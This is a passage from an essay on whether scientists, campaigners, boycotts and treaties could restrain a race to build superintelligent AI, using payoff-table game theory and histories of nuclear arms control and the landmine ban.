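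Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a cascade rarely begins before a third of states have adopted the norm, which today would mean about 65 of the United Nations' 193 members. They admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will, so the figure describes past cases, and reaching it would not guarantee success. It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. The United States was not critical to the ban on landmines, which spread without it and could still protect people wherever other armies gave up their mines. But frontier AI is concentrated in two countries, so if 65 others banned superintelligence, most of the companies able to attempt it would be free to carry on.

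Norms also spread more easily when they are clear and specific, or when they resemble a rule people already accept. Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns were particularly effective when they concerned bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people and the chain from cause to injury was short. This describes an autonomous weapon killing a bystander, but not a loss of control that may happen in several years, after a series of technical steps that few people understand.

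### Direct pressure on companies

Activists can also pressure a company directly, without waiting for a law. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) calls this private politics. Activists choose an issue and a company, publicise the company's conduct, and threaten its sales or reputation until it changes. *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) traces their influence to the possibility that the public will support the cause.

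A good issue for a boycott is easy to explain, morally compelling and attractive to the media. A good target sells to consumers who can easily switch to a competitor, as drivers could when they boycotted Shell. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses are less exposed. A consumer chatbot is therefore fairly easy to boycott, unlike a model that a bank has built into its own software. The company's record matters too. Jesse Jackson's 1982 campaign against the brewer Anheuser-Busch failed partly because the company had a good record of employing minorities and publicised it aggressively.

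Baron suspects that most boycotts fail, though people mostly remember the ones that worked. But counting failures may understate activists' influence, because some companies change their policies in advance to avoid becoming targets. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, by Baron and Diermeier, includes this kind of reputation-building in its model of how activists choose targets. Reputation-building can also backfire. When BP, which had presented itself as the responsible oil company, sought to drill in an Arctic wildlife refuge, environmental groups used its promises against it. An AI company that advertises its caution exposes itself to the same tactic.

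Employees can apply pressure from inside. During the Brent Spar boycott, worker representatives on the supervisory board of Shell's German company also objected to the plan. Staff probably have more power in frontier AI than in oil, because their skills are scarce and a researcher who resigns can take those skills to a competitor.

### What the routes do to the payoffs

By convincing leaders that the race is dangerous, experts can raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 and so turn the prisoner's dilemma above into an assurance game.

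The experts have to convince both governments. If government A values mutual restraint at 5 but government B still values it at 3, B will race whatever A does. A expects this, so it still races. Experts who persuade only their own government may therefore not change what it does.

Once both governments are convinced, the remaining obstacle is trust, measured here as p, the probability each assigns to the other holding back. Haas's experts are less useful here because they explain how a problem works, not what other states intend. Track-two dialogue can help through unofficial talks between experts from rival states who have access to their governments but do not speak for them. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that it may work gradually, as repeated contact makes trust a habit. Verification, which lets each party check that the other is keeping an agreement, is more direct. If p rises from 40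 to 60 per cent, restraint is worth 3 on average and racing 2.8, so both sides hold back. Neither dialogue nor verification would help in the prisoner's dilemma.

Domestic politics can lower p as well. Putnam distinguishes a leader who breaks a promise for advantage from one who cannot keep one because people at home refuse to ratify it. China might believe an American president's promise and still doubt that Congress would honour it.

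Public pressure changes a different number, c, the total penalty an actor faces for racing. Voters can punish a government that races, foreign allies can withhold favours, and customers can leave a company. A norm adds stigma, the damage to reputation from doing something that most people consider unacceptable, which can affect even a state that never accepted the rule.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing yields 1 more than restraint, so both states hold back once the penalty for racing, c, is greater than 1. In the assurance game, if the other state holds back with probability p, restraint yields an average of 5p and racing yields 1 + 3p − c, so restraint is better when p is greater than (1 − c)/2.

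| Cost of racing to each state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both race | Each holds back if p is above 1/2 |
| 0.5 | Both race | Each holds back if p is above 1/4 |
| More than 1 | Both hold back | Both hold back |

A penalty of 0.5 for racing has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, but it halves the trust needed for cooperation in the assurance game. Campaigners who can impose only a modest penalty therefore depend heavily on experts having already convinced the leaders on both sides. Otherwise, they have to impose a penalty larger than the gain from racing, which is hard when the gain is a military lead.

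### When pressure reaches only one side

So far, both states have faced the same penalty for racing. Suppose instead that a campaign in A lowers A's payoff from racing by 1.5, while B has no such campaign. The prisoner's dilemma then has these payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 0 | −0.5, 1 |

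A now does better by holding back, whatever B does, but B still does better by racing. A's payoff falls from 1 to 0, while B's rises from 1 to 4. The campaigners have changed their own country's choice, but have left it worse off and its rival better off. The world may still be somewhat safer, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model a race usually becomes more dangerous as more teams join it, but that is unlikely to console A's leaders much.

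Companies face the same problem. A boycott of one developer may send its customers to another that is no more careful, so Baron's 2001 theory covers how private politics affects a company's position against its competitors. Activists can reduce the problem by targeting the whole industry or steering customers towards the most careful company. The 2001 campaign against Esso took the second approach, contrasting Esso with oil companies that accepted the evidence on global warming.

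Pressure on only one government can work in the assurance game. Suppose both governments value mutual restraint at 5, each puts the chance that the other will hold back (p) at 40 per cent, and outside pressure lowers A's payoff from racing by 0.5. A expects 2 from restraint and 1.7 from racing, so it holds back. B faces no such pressure and expects 2.2 from racing, so it races at first. But if B can verify that A has stopped, it does better by stopping too, because it gets 5 instead of 4. This depends on whether B believes in the danger and can see what A is doing.

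American campaigners can organise, sue, strike and vote, while Chinese campaigners mostly cannot, so public pressure is likely to fall mainly on the American side. Outsiders may still influence closed political systems. Risse-Kappen (1994) argues in *Ideas do not float freely* that people who promote ideas across borders need a channel into the political system and partners inside it who can build a winning coalition. Open systems have more channels than closed ones, but a coalition in an open system has to overcome many opponents. In a closed system, an adviser the leader listens to may not need a broad coalition.

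One study compared how three countries responded to "common security", the idea that rivals can be safe only if each also makes the other feel safe. By its count, the idea reached Soviet policy less than four years after an international commission promoted it, but took about ten years to win general acceptance in West Germany. It remained a minority view in the United States. Matthew Evangelista, who studied contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, also found that it was hard to gain access to the Soviet state, but that the state could act quickly once its leader was persuaded.

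This suggests a division of labour, with public alliances trying mainly to influence Washington and academic alliances Beijing. But the evidence is thin, because both scholars rely heavily on the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power without firm convictions about foreign policy and wanted new ideas. Risse-Kappen concedes that one cannot separate the ideas that changed Soviet policy from those that justified changes the leaders already needed. A leader who can change policy quickly can also reverse it, so a rival has less reason to rely on the change.

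### The sceptics

Many scholars of international politics think these routes make only a marginal difference. The realist John Mearsheimer argued in the 1990s that international institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little effect of their own. In his view, states cannot be sure of one another's intentions, so they worry about who gains more from cooperation as well as whether they gain. *Constructivism and Peaceful Change* lists Mearsheimer among scholars who treated norms and identity as by-products of material power.

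Suppose this argument is right and A cares only about the difference between its payoff and B's. In the payoff table, mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both worth 0 to A, racing alone is worth 4, and holding back alone is worth −4. A does better by racing whatever B does. Experts cannot change that by making mutual restraint more valuable to both sides equally, because the difference is 0 whether each side gets 3 or 5.

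The best reply starts from Mearsheimer's own assumption that states want above all to survive. Getting ahead of a rival is worthless to a state if the race destroys it. If leaders believe uncontrolled AI could destroy their state, a realist should expect them to take an interest in restraint, and experts try to change what leaders believe. Risse-Kappen adds that power alone cannot explain the specific content of the change in Soviet foreign policy in the 1980s. The declining Soviet Union had several options, and ideas influenced which one it took. Neither point removes the fear that a rival will cheat, so realists are right that persuasion without verification would achieve little.

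Daniel Drezner, in his work on global regulation, objects that effective international rules need prior agreement among the great powers, which he defines by the size of their markets. When those powers disagree, he argues, campaigners and smaller states may produce declarations and rival standards, but not rules that work everywhere. The usual reply is that norms such as the landmine ban have spread without the United States. This reply is weak for frontier AI, because the states staying out would be the ones with the technology.

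Outsiders could help to produce the great-power agreement that Drezner treats as the starting point, by influencing how those governments form their preferences. At Bonn, three of the world's largest economies agreed only after minorities within their governments had used foreign pressure to win arguments at home. Drezner is probably right that no limit on frontier AI will work without Washington and Beijing, but that could be true whether or not campaigners and scientists can move them.

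A treaty may change little even when the great powers sign it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties largely because most treaties ask for little more than the signatories would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements create a stronger temptation to cheat and so need stronger penalties. In the terms used here, a treaty that requires states to stop racing in a prisoner's dilemma needs a c greater than the gain from racing.

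Bonn is again the most useful counterexample. Putnam judges that the governments would very probably not have adopted the same policies, on the same scale and at the same time, without the agreement, though he admits that this is hard to prove. The Germans and Japanese had carried out their promises more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. The deal set no penalty if he broke his promise, but he kept it because breaking it would have seriously harmed him politically and diplomatically. But these governments were allies that expected to keep dealing with one another, and none of them risked military inferiority if another cheated. Rivals in AI would have much more to fear from a broken promise, and would probably want far better ways to detect one before promising anything themselves.

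## Did scientists and protesters move the nuclear powers?

For more than forty years, American and Soviet leaders could build more nuclear weapons or hold back together, a choice like the one in the payoff tables above. Scientists and protesters tried to influence them throughout, and historians can now read some of the records that would show whether they succeeded. The results ranged from complete failure in 1946 to a 1987 treaty under which both countries destroyed a whole class of missiles.

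### International control of the bomb

The first campaigners had helped to build the bomb. In June 1945, scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, warned that using the bomb on Japan would start an arms race and make an agreement on nuclear weapons harder to reach. They urged the government not to use it, according to Lawrence Wittner's *Nuclear Protest Movements*. In July, the physicist Leo Szilard and 68 colleagues petitioned President Truman (Gronlund, 2023, *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*). But the Chicago scientists had no formal way to reach the officials who made the decision, according to *Organizational Dynamics of Atomic Scientists*, and most of their memoranda went no further than internal committees.

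After Hiroshima, the scientists took their case to the public and founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, which had some 3,000 members at its height. Szilard and the chemist James Franck argued that the science behind the bomb could not stay secret, as the CERN Courier explains, and that any country with the right uranium or plutonium would be able to make one. So they wanted international control of those materials. Others wanted a world government. Four scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, wrote to 154 prominent people, mostly American and British, to ask how to create one, and the magazine Inkstick reports that more than 100 replied.

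The scientists did well in domestic politics. A bill introduced in October 1945 would have given the armed forces a large say over atomic energy, and researchers who knew one another from the wartime laboratories quickly organised against it, according to the American Physical Society (APS). In 1946 Congress passed a law that put a civilian commission in charge instead. But the law also forbade the government to share atomic secrets, even with Britain, which was nearly the opposite of what the scientists wanted internationally.

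Their ideas also reached American foreign policy. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory, was the main scientific influence on a State Department report of March 1946. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. A country that owned such a plant would be in violation, so inspectors would not have to judge its intentions.

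Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. A UN commission approved Baruch's version in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

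On the scale of results used here, the scientists changed what the US government said, but neither government gave anything up. The scientists clearly influenced the proposal, whose central idea came from a committee that Oppenheimer guided. Better terms probably would not have saved it. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he had little reason to stop while only the United States had one. Each government also wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, and experts' warnings to both sides could not remove the risk of going first.

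### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was equal to 15 million tons of TNT, much more than the bomb's designers expected. Radioactive fallout made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, in waters that were supposed to be safe, and one of them died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the accident drew attention to an arms race that had been largely secret, and how scientists then disputed official assurances that fallout was almost harmless. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, calculated that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity.

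The protesters wanted governments to stop all nuclear tests. In 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling began a petition that about 11,000 scientists from 49 countries signed, including 2,875 Americans. A new campaign group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, grew to about 25,000 members. Parents had particular reason to worry, because a survey in St Louis tested children's baby teeth for strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout.

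Governments responded slowly and then reversed themselves. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced a halt to testing in 1958 and President Eisenhower joined him some months later, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed. Some of the largest explosions in history took place over the next year and a half, when the protests were already several years old. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids tests everywhere except underground. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

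Underground tests stayed legal because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check for them. Seismometers can detect an underground explosion, but American opponents of a ban argued that the Soviet Union could hide one in a huge cavern, weakening the signal by a factor of 300. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) call this claim exaggerated in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. The US government wanted at least eight inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. In Putnam's terms, their win-sets did not overlap. Scientists argued on both sides, and those who distrusted a ban, such as the hydrogen bomb designer Edward Teller, made it harder for its supporters to speak for science.

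The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty protected the public from much radiation but did little to constrain the armed forces. To win over the Senate, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground testing, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after signing the treaty than before. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who has worked on arms control since the 1980s, therefore classes it as an environmental treaty in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025).

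Even this modest treaty may owe less to protest than it seems. *Pugwash and the Bomb* (Spencer, 2007) describes it as hastily arranged after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two countries came close to nuclear war. The crisis explains the timing better than the protests do, because people had been protesting for years without getting a treaty. Kennedy also hoped that a test ban would hinder China's efforts to build a bomb.

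But the crisis does not explain why frightened leaders chose to restrict nuclear tests in particular. The 1958 halt came four years before it, and Khrushchev had rejected a ban on atmospheric tests that Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed in September 1961. The 1963 treaty also banned the kind of test that had frightened the public. This suggests that the protests mattered but does not prove it, because atmospheric tests were also the easiest to detect without inspectors, so governments that cared nothing for public opinion might have banned the same tests. Still, the most likely explanation is that the protests made a test ban a regular subject of diplomacy, and the crisis persuaded Khrushchev to accept a limited one. Spencer herself thinks that the "Ban the Bomb" marches did much to bring about the treaty.

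### Pugwash and missile defence

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others published a manifesto that urged scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries gathered in the Canadian village of Pugwash, at the estate of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting. The Pugwash conferences became the best-known example of track-two dialogue. Participants were supposed to come as individuals, but the Soviet government decided which of its scientists could go and sent "interpreters" to watch them.

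The conferences are best known for helping to limit missile defence. American scientists had two reasons to think that missile defence would make both countries less safe, even though it only shoots down other weapons.

The first argument was that defences would speed up the arms race. Suppose a country believes it can deter an attack as long as 100 of its warheads would get through. It needs 100 surviving warheads if its rival has no defences, 200 if the rival's interceptors might stop half of them, and 500 if they might stop 80 per cent. Cautious generals will ask for 500 even if the interceptors barely work. The rival then faces five times as many warheads and has a reason to build more of its own. Something like this happened in the 1960s. The Soviet Union deployed 64 interceptors around Moscow, and the United States developed missiles that could each carry several warheads, which added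 thousands of warheads to its arsenal.

The scientists also feared that defences would make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and enough interceptors to stop 100. If one side attacks first and destroys 900 of the other's warheads on the ground, it could intercept the remaining 100. But the same interceptors would stop only a tenth of a first strike by all 1,000. Each side would therefore be much safer striking first, and would know that the other was thinking the same.

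Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* shows that American experts had worked out this argument at home. Many of them had access to the government. Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, directed the staff of a 1957 study that convinced him that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war. Around 1960 he took part in a Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control with McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger, who both later served as national security adviser.

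Soviet scientists were harder to convince. The head of their Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but seemed more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Two American scientists who met him before and after thought these conversations had changed his mind. A smaller Soviet-American study group grew out of Pugwash and met until 1975. Its chairmen were the Harvard chemist Paul Doty and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to Gronlund, a 1968 *Scientific American* article by the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe also influenced Soviet scientists.

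The Soviet leadership changed its position over the same years. In June 1967 President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin angrily rejected the idea because he saw defence as moral and attack as immoral. At a Pugwash conference that year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, and the dispute reached political leaders in Moscow. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group in December. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites, and from 1974 to one.

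Matthew Evangelista made the fullest case for the scientists in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*. He showed that Soviet participants had personal access to the leadership, that they argued for limits when it was considering them, and that the government came to use their reasoning. But nobody has found a record of a scientist persuading Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and there are other ways to explain what he did:

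- Soviet leaders heard the same argument from American officials, both before and during the negotiations.
- They may have repeated it mainly to show that they were willing to negotiate.
- They badly wanted an agreement that would improve relations with the United States.
- Their own interceptors worked poorly, so they may have thought that they were giving up very little.

The last possibility matters most. If Soviet leaders still had hopes for missile defence, they needed a reason to abandon it, and the scientists' argument is the most likely one. If they had already given up on it, they would probably have signed the treaty anyway. The surviving evidence is not enough to tell which is right.

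Pugwash seems less necessary in Adler's account than in Evangelista's. In Adler's view, the US government chose the experts' ideas as its basis for negotiation, so its own diplomats would have taken them to Moscow even if Pugwash had never met. The conferences could still have helped by letting Soviet officials hear the argument from their own scientists, whom they had more reason to trust.

*Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes a 1972 report in which Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the test ban, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. He was reporting to his own academy on the group's achievements, so he had reason to be generous. Spencer, also a Pugwash member, knows of no independent proof for most of these contributions,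 though she considers the evidence on the ABM Treaty abundant.

There is better evidence that outsiders changed American policy. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a missile defence system with nuclear-armed interceptors, and the army decided to put 13 of its 17 sites near big cities. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, wrote fact sheets and gave talks for residents who did not want nuclear warheads in their suburbs. When defence officials came to explain the project, they met an angry and well-informed audience. President Nixon cancelled Sentinel in March 1969 and replaced it with a system that would mainly protect missile bases. That August the Senate came within one vote of stopping the replacement. Von Hippel concludes that Nixon had to trade the replacement for limits on the Soviet system while he still could.

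The residents could object to a missile site without understanding the theory of deterrence. The scientists gave them better arguments, and the residents' anger gave members of Congress a reason to listen to the scientists. But the treaty that followed did little to slow the arms race. The accompanying agreement on offensive weapons limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986.

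### The Freeze, Gorbachev and the INF Treaty

The Reagan administration took office in 1981 with plans for thousands of accurate new warheads, and some of its officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. The Nuclear Freeze campaign demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982, about a million people attended its rally in New York. Wittner cites polls in which at least 70 per cent of Americans supported a freeze, and voters approved it in nine of the ten states that voted on it that autumn.

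The nuclear freeze movement failed to win its main demand. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, but the Senate rejected one, and Reagan easily won re-election in 1984. European protesters also failed to stop the deployment of new American missiles, which began in late 1983.

The protests affected what Reagan offered. In November 1981 he proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel those missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its equivalent ones. Several of his officials expected Moscow to refuse, which would have answered the protesters without the United States giving up any missiles. Wittner argues that Reagan made such offers to take support away from the peace movement, and that the Soviet government later startled American officials by accepting them. It was then difficult for the United States to withdraw a proposal it had made largely for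 show.

Von Hippel also thinks that the Freeze protests took Reagan by surprise and that Reagan responded with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the plan for space-based missile defences he announced in March 1983. If he is right, public pressure produced a programme that most arms control scientists thought would make the arms race worse. About 6,500 academic scientists and engineers pledged to refuse SDI funding.

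Soviet scientists had more direct influence on their government. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had helped to review Soviet proposals for missile defence, travelled to Britain with Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1984 and became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power in March 1985. A committee he had founded advised against copying SDI because cheap countermeasures could defeat it. In April 1985 Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, gave his Soviet contacts a political reason to reduce missiles as well, arguing that SDI would lose its support in the United States if both countries were already doing so.

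Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He had planned to stop for five months but kept extending the halt through 1986, although Reagan refused to join. This put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage, since American laboratories went on testing while Soviet ones could not. Wittner writes that Gorbachev acted at the suggestion of Western disarmament groups. The suggestion may have mattered, but Gorbachev was also looking for ways to show that he differed from his predecessors.

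Scientists then helped with verification. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that Soviet and American scientists monitor each other's test sites. Velikhov got government approval over a weekend, and by July American seismologists were setting up instruments around the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. For decades Soviet leaders had refused to let foreign governments make frequent inspections, yet within weeks they allowed a private group to set up monitoring.

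von Hippel and colleagues, who took part in much of this work, report that Soviet openness had a dramatic effect in Congress. In August 1986 the House voted to halt all but the smallest American tests as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate took another six years to agree, by which time the Soviet Union no longer existed. Congress finally imposed a halt in 1992, and it also required the government to negotiate a complete test ban.

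The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty came sooner. Gorbachev had refused any missile deal unless Reagan accepted limits on SDI. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, publicly urged him to drop this condition. Later that month Gorbachev dropped it for intermediate-range missiles. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had privately recommended the same thing, so it is hard to say how much Sakharov influenced the decision.

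The treaty, signed in December, eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Of the four episodes, this is the clearest case of both governments giving up weapons they had paid for and deployed. But the treaty did not require them to destroy the warheads, because officials thought verifying their destruction would be too intrusive.

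### The dispute over influence

Historians disagree about how much of this the outsiders caused. Wittner gives protesters a large share of the credit for the 1958 testing halt, the first arms control treaties and the INF Treaty. Evangelista gives most weight to scientists who had contacts in Moscow. Paul Rubinson's *Redefining Science* (2016) is more sceptical, arguing that the American security establishment contained scientists' dissent partly by drawing them into technical debates on its own terms. Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) argues that American leaders never accepted a nuclear stalemate, and used arms control to steer competition towards areas where the United States was stronger. If Green is right, the ABM Treaty is weaker evidence of persuasion than it appears.

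Others explain the agreements of the 1980s with little reference to scientists or protesters. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline left Soviet leaders with little choice but to reduce their commitments. Paul Lettow finds that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for decades and wanted to abolish them. Supporters of "peace through strength" say that Moscow negotiated seriously only because NATO had deployed its missiles despite the protests.

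All these factors probably mattered, and Evangelista includes several of them in his explanation. Rough equality between the two arsenals made limits acceptable to both sides, as they had not been in 1946. The expense of the arms race and memories of the Second World War pushed Soviet leaders towards restraint. But Risse-Kappen pointed out that these pressures left them several options. Soviet economic weakness does not explain why Gorbachev allowed American seismologists into Kazakhstan, or why he stopped insisting on limits to SDI. Reagan sincerely disliked nuclear weapons, but he already did in 1981, when his government was planning a large build-up.

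The rival explanations therefore explain well why leaders became willing to make a deal, but scientists and protesters had more influence over what the deal covered and how each side could check it. In 1988, for example, the two governments measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped them ratify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Gronlund attributes the ratification to a few scientists, including Cochran and Velikhov, who had proposed the joint measurements. In 1991, the MIT physicist Thomas Neff suggested to a Soviet official that uranium from old warheads could become fuel for American power stations. The resulting programme used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads. A specific proposal like this is easier to trace to one person than a change in a government's general outlook.

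Much of the evidence comes from participants, including von Hippel, Sagdeev, Cochran and Spencer, and people who spend years on a cause tend to remember the meetings that went well. Kraft and colleagues point out that many of the relevant documents are still classified, and that informal conversations are hard to trace even when the archives open. Some critics saw scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Soviet attempts to influence Western debates are well documented, but Kraft and colleagues find their overall effect on policy far from clear.

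Von Hippel argues that scientists sometimes succeed because politicians are more likely to listen when the public is engaged. The Sentinel case supports him best, because Congress had already heard the scientists' objections but took them seriously only after suburban residents protested. The fallout scare and the Freeze also fit his explanation. But the public was also deeply alarmed in 1945 and 1946, and plans for international control still failed. Public attention seems to help scientists only when their government can act alone or when the rival government is also willing to make a deal.

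His rule also works only for democracies. The Soviet Union had no independent peace movement with any influence on policy, and Spencer notes that people who challenged the government risked prison or worse. Soviet scientists relied instead on direct access to the leadership, which helped them under Gorbachev but depended on the leader's goodwill. Khrushchev, for example, ignored Sakharov's pleas for fewer large tests.

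### What remains of the treaties

The treaties of 1972 and 1987 are no longer in force. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to deploy a new missile defence system. The first Trump administration left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that violated it, which Russia denied.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is still in force. Countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has not taken effect because nine of the states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Even so, only North Korea is known to have carried out a full nuclear test since 1998. That restraint is now less secure. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*), and Trump accused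 Russia and China of already conducting tests, which they deny.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also expired on 5 February 2026. The 2010 treaty held each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation during the war in Ukraine but said it would keep to the limits, and later offered to do so for a year after the treaty ended. Trump rejected the offer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*. Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) had warned that, for the first time since the early 1970s, the two countries would have neither binding limits on these forces nor a new agreement under negotiation. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

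The world still has about 85 per cent fewer warheads than at the 1986 peak, so the end of the treaties has not undone the reductions. But von Hippel and colleagues estimate that the total has probably risen by a few hundred in the past three years, because China is expanding its arsenal.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Their declaration contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and set no timetable for the talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). That morning Trump said that when he asks China to stop building nuclear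 weapons, the Chinese ask whether he would cut 2,000 American ones, which he called "a hard thing" for him to do.

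## What do bans achieve when the great powers stay out?

Every nuclear agreement between Washington and Moscow needed the consent of both. In the 1990s campaigners tried a different strategy, in which willing governments write a treaty without the great powers and hope that stigma will restrain those powers anyway.

The strategy grew out of frustration with the usual way of negotiating over weapons. The main forum for rules on conventional arms is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Any member can block a rule, so the CCW tends to produce rules that the most reluctant military power can accept. Campaigners can get a stricter text by leaving the forum and working with governments that already want a ban, but the countries with the most weapons probably won't sign it.

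Supporters argue that stigma still affects those countries through condemnation abroad, trouble with allies that have signed, and awkward questions at home. In the terms used above, the ban raises c, the penalty for carrying on. But stigma can restrain a government only while the damage to its reputation outweighs the weapon's value to it.

### The landmine campaign

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it, whether soldier or child, and can stay live for decades after a war. In 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). The Red Cross, whose surgeons were treating the victims, came to support a ban.

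The campaigners first tried the CCW, but in May 1996 its members agreed only to tighten their restrictions on mines. That October, Canada invited sympathetic governments to a meeting in Ottawa. As it ended, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a ban that nobody had yet negotiated.

The Ottawa Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. Governments settled the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide disputes. The United States took part and asked for several changes, including an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay before some of the ban applied. The other governments refused. That December, 122 countries signed the treaty, but the United States did not. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) and its coordinator,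 Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize the same year.

*Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price, 1998) explains how campaigners changed policy on antipersonnel mines, a military subject on which governments usually listen to their generals. The campaigners made the injuries from mines a political issue by publicising them, and built an international network. They also "grafted" the new norm onto older ones, such as the rule against attacking civilians and the taboo on chemical weapons. They reversed the burden of proof, so that governments had to explain in public why they needed mines. This was hard to do convincingly. A Red Cross study of 26 conflicts, published in 1996, found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome.

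In Price's account, some leaders were sincerely persuaded and then recruited others, while many governments followed because they wanted to be counted among the respectable ones. The second group matters for what came later, because a government that joins for its reputation may leave when it has a more urgent concern.

The landmine campaign also had everything that Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, finds security campaigns need: considerable uncertainty about policy, a chance to reframe the issue, ample resources and strategic partners. It also asked most armies to give up only a cheap, old weapon that they could do without.

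### What the United States, Russia and China did

The treaty had a large effect on its members. By 2025, 94 of its 166 members had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's annual survey. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. The survey now lists 12 countries, all outside the treaty, as producers or possible producers, and only four of them (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) seem to be actively making or developing mines.

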